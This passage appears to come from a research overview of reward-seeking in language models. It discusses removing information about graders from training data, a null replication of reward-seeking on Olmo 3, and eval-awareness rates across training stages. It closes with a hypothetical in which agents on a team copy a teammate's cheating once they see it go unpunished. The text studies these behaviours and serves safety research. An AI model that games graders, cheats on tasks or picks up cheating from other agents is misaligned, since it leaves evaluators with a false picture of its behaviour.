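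Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes how removing general information about graders from a model's training data could backfire. Developers might do this in the hope that the model will care less about its score. Current models tend to follow automated graders' criteria literally, but pay more attention to the purpose of a task when a person is judging. A model that knew less about graders might lose this distinction and follow human judges' criteria just as literally. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but argues that researchers understand too little about models' motives to rule it out.

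### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model with saved versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so outsiders can run the same comparison. The attempt did not reproduce the increase in reward-seeking.

One possible explanation, based on the toy model, is that Olmo's training was too short or too narrow for reasoning about reward to take over, as in the example with one environment. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3's training to compare the two runs.

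The starting points may also have differed. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks how often the model writes that it is being tested, which is a related behaviour. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose when the model learned to imitate written examples, collapsed when it then trained on preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. If the preference stage suppressed reasoning about graders in the same way, Olmo would have begun reinforcement learning with a very low p and, under the toy model, would have needed more varied training to become a reward-seeker.

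Olmo may simply not have believed the synthetic documents, and the method can detect reward-seeking only if the model believes what it reads about its grader. The project was also small, so noise could have hidden a smaller effect. vigji did the work during a training course and released the code, documents and results, so others can check this.

The null result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning with a grader automatically produces a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show that more training of the same kind would be harmless. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning than its predecessor, on the same data, and its outputs mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. Mentioning a test is not the same as siding with a grader, but comparing the two versions would be an easy way to check whether longer training makes a model more likely to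 do the second.

### Agents that influence one another

All these studies examine one model at a time, but developers increasingly use agents in teams. Tests of a single agent could miss behaviour that depends on what other agents do.

Suppose each agent in a team rarely cheats when it works alone, but readily does so once it sees a teammate cheat and get away with it. If the agents can see one another's work, one case of cheating could spread through the whole team.

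This would be influence between already trained models, not learning by self-play, because the agents' weights would stay the same. A teammate's behaviour would change only what an agent observes, and the same policy would respond differently. The policy would already have contained the tendency to cheat, but an agent working alone would seldom have shown it.

Even a complete description of each agent's training might not reveal this, particularly if the agent had always trained alone, because a team's behaviour also depends on which agents meet, what they can see of one another's work and who cheats first. A developer who tested these agents one at a time would conclude that they rarely cheat, and would badly underestimate how often they cheat together.
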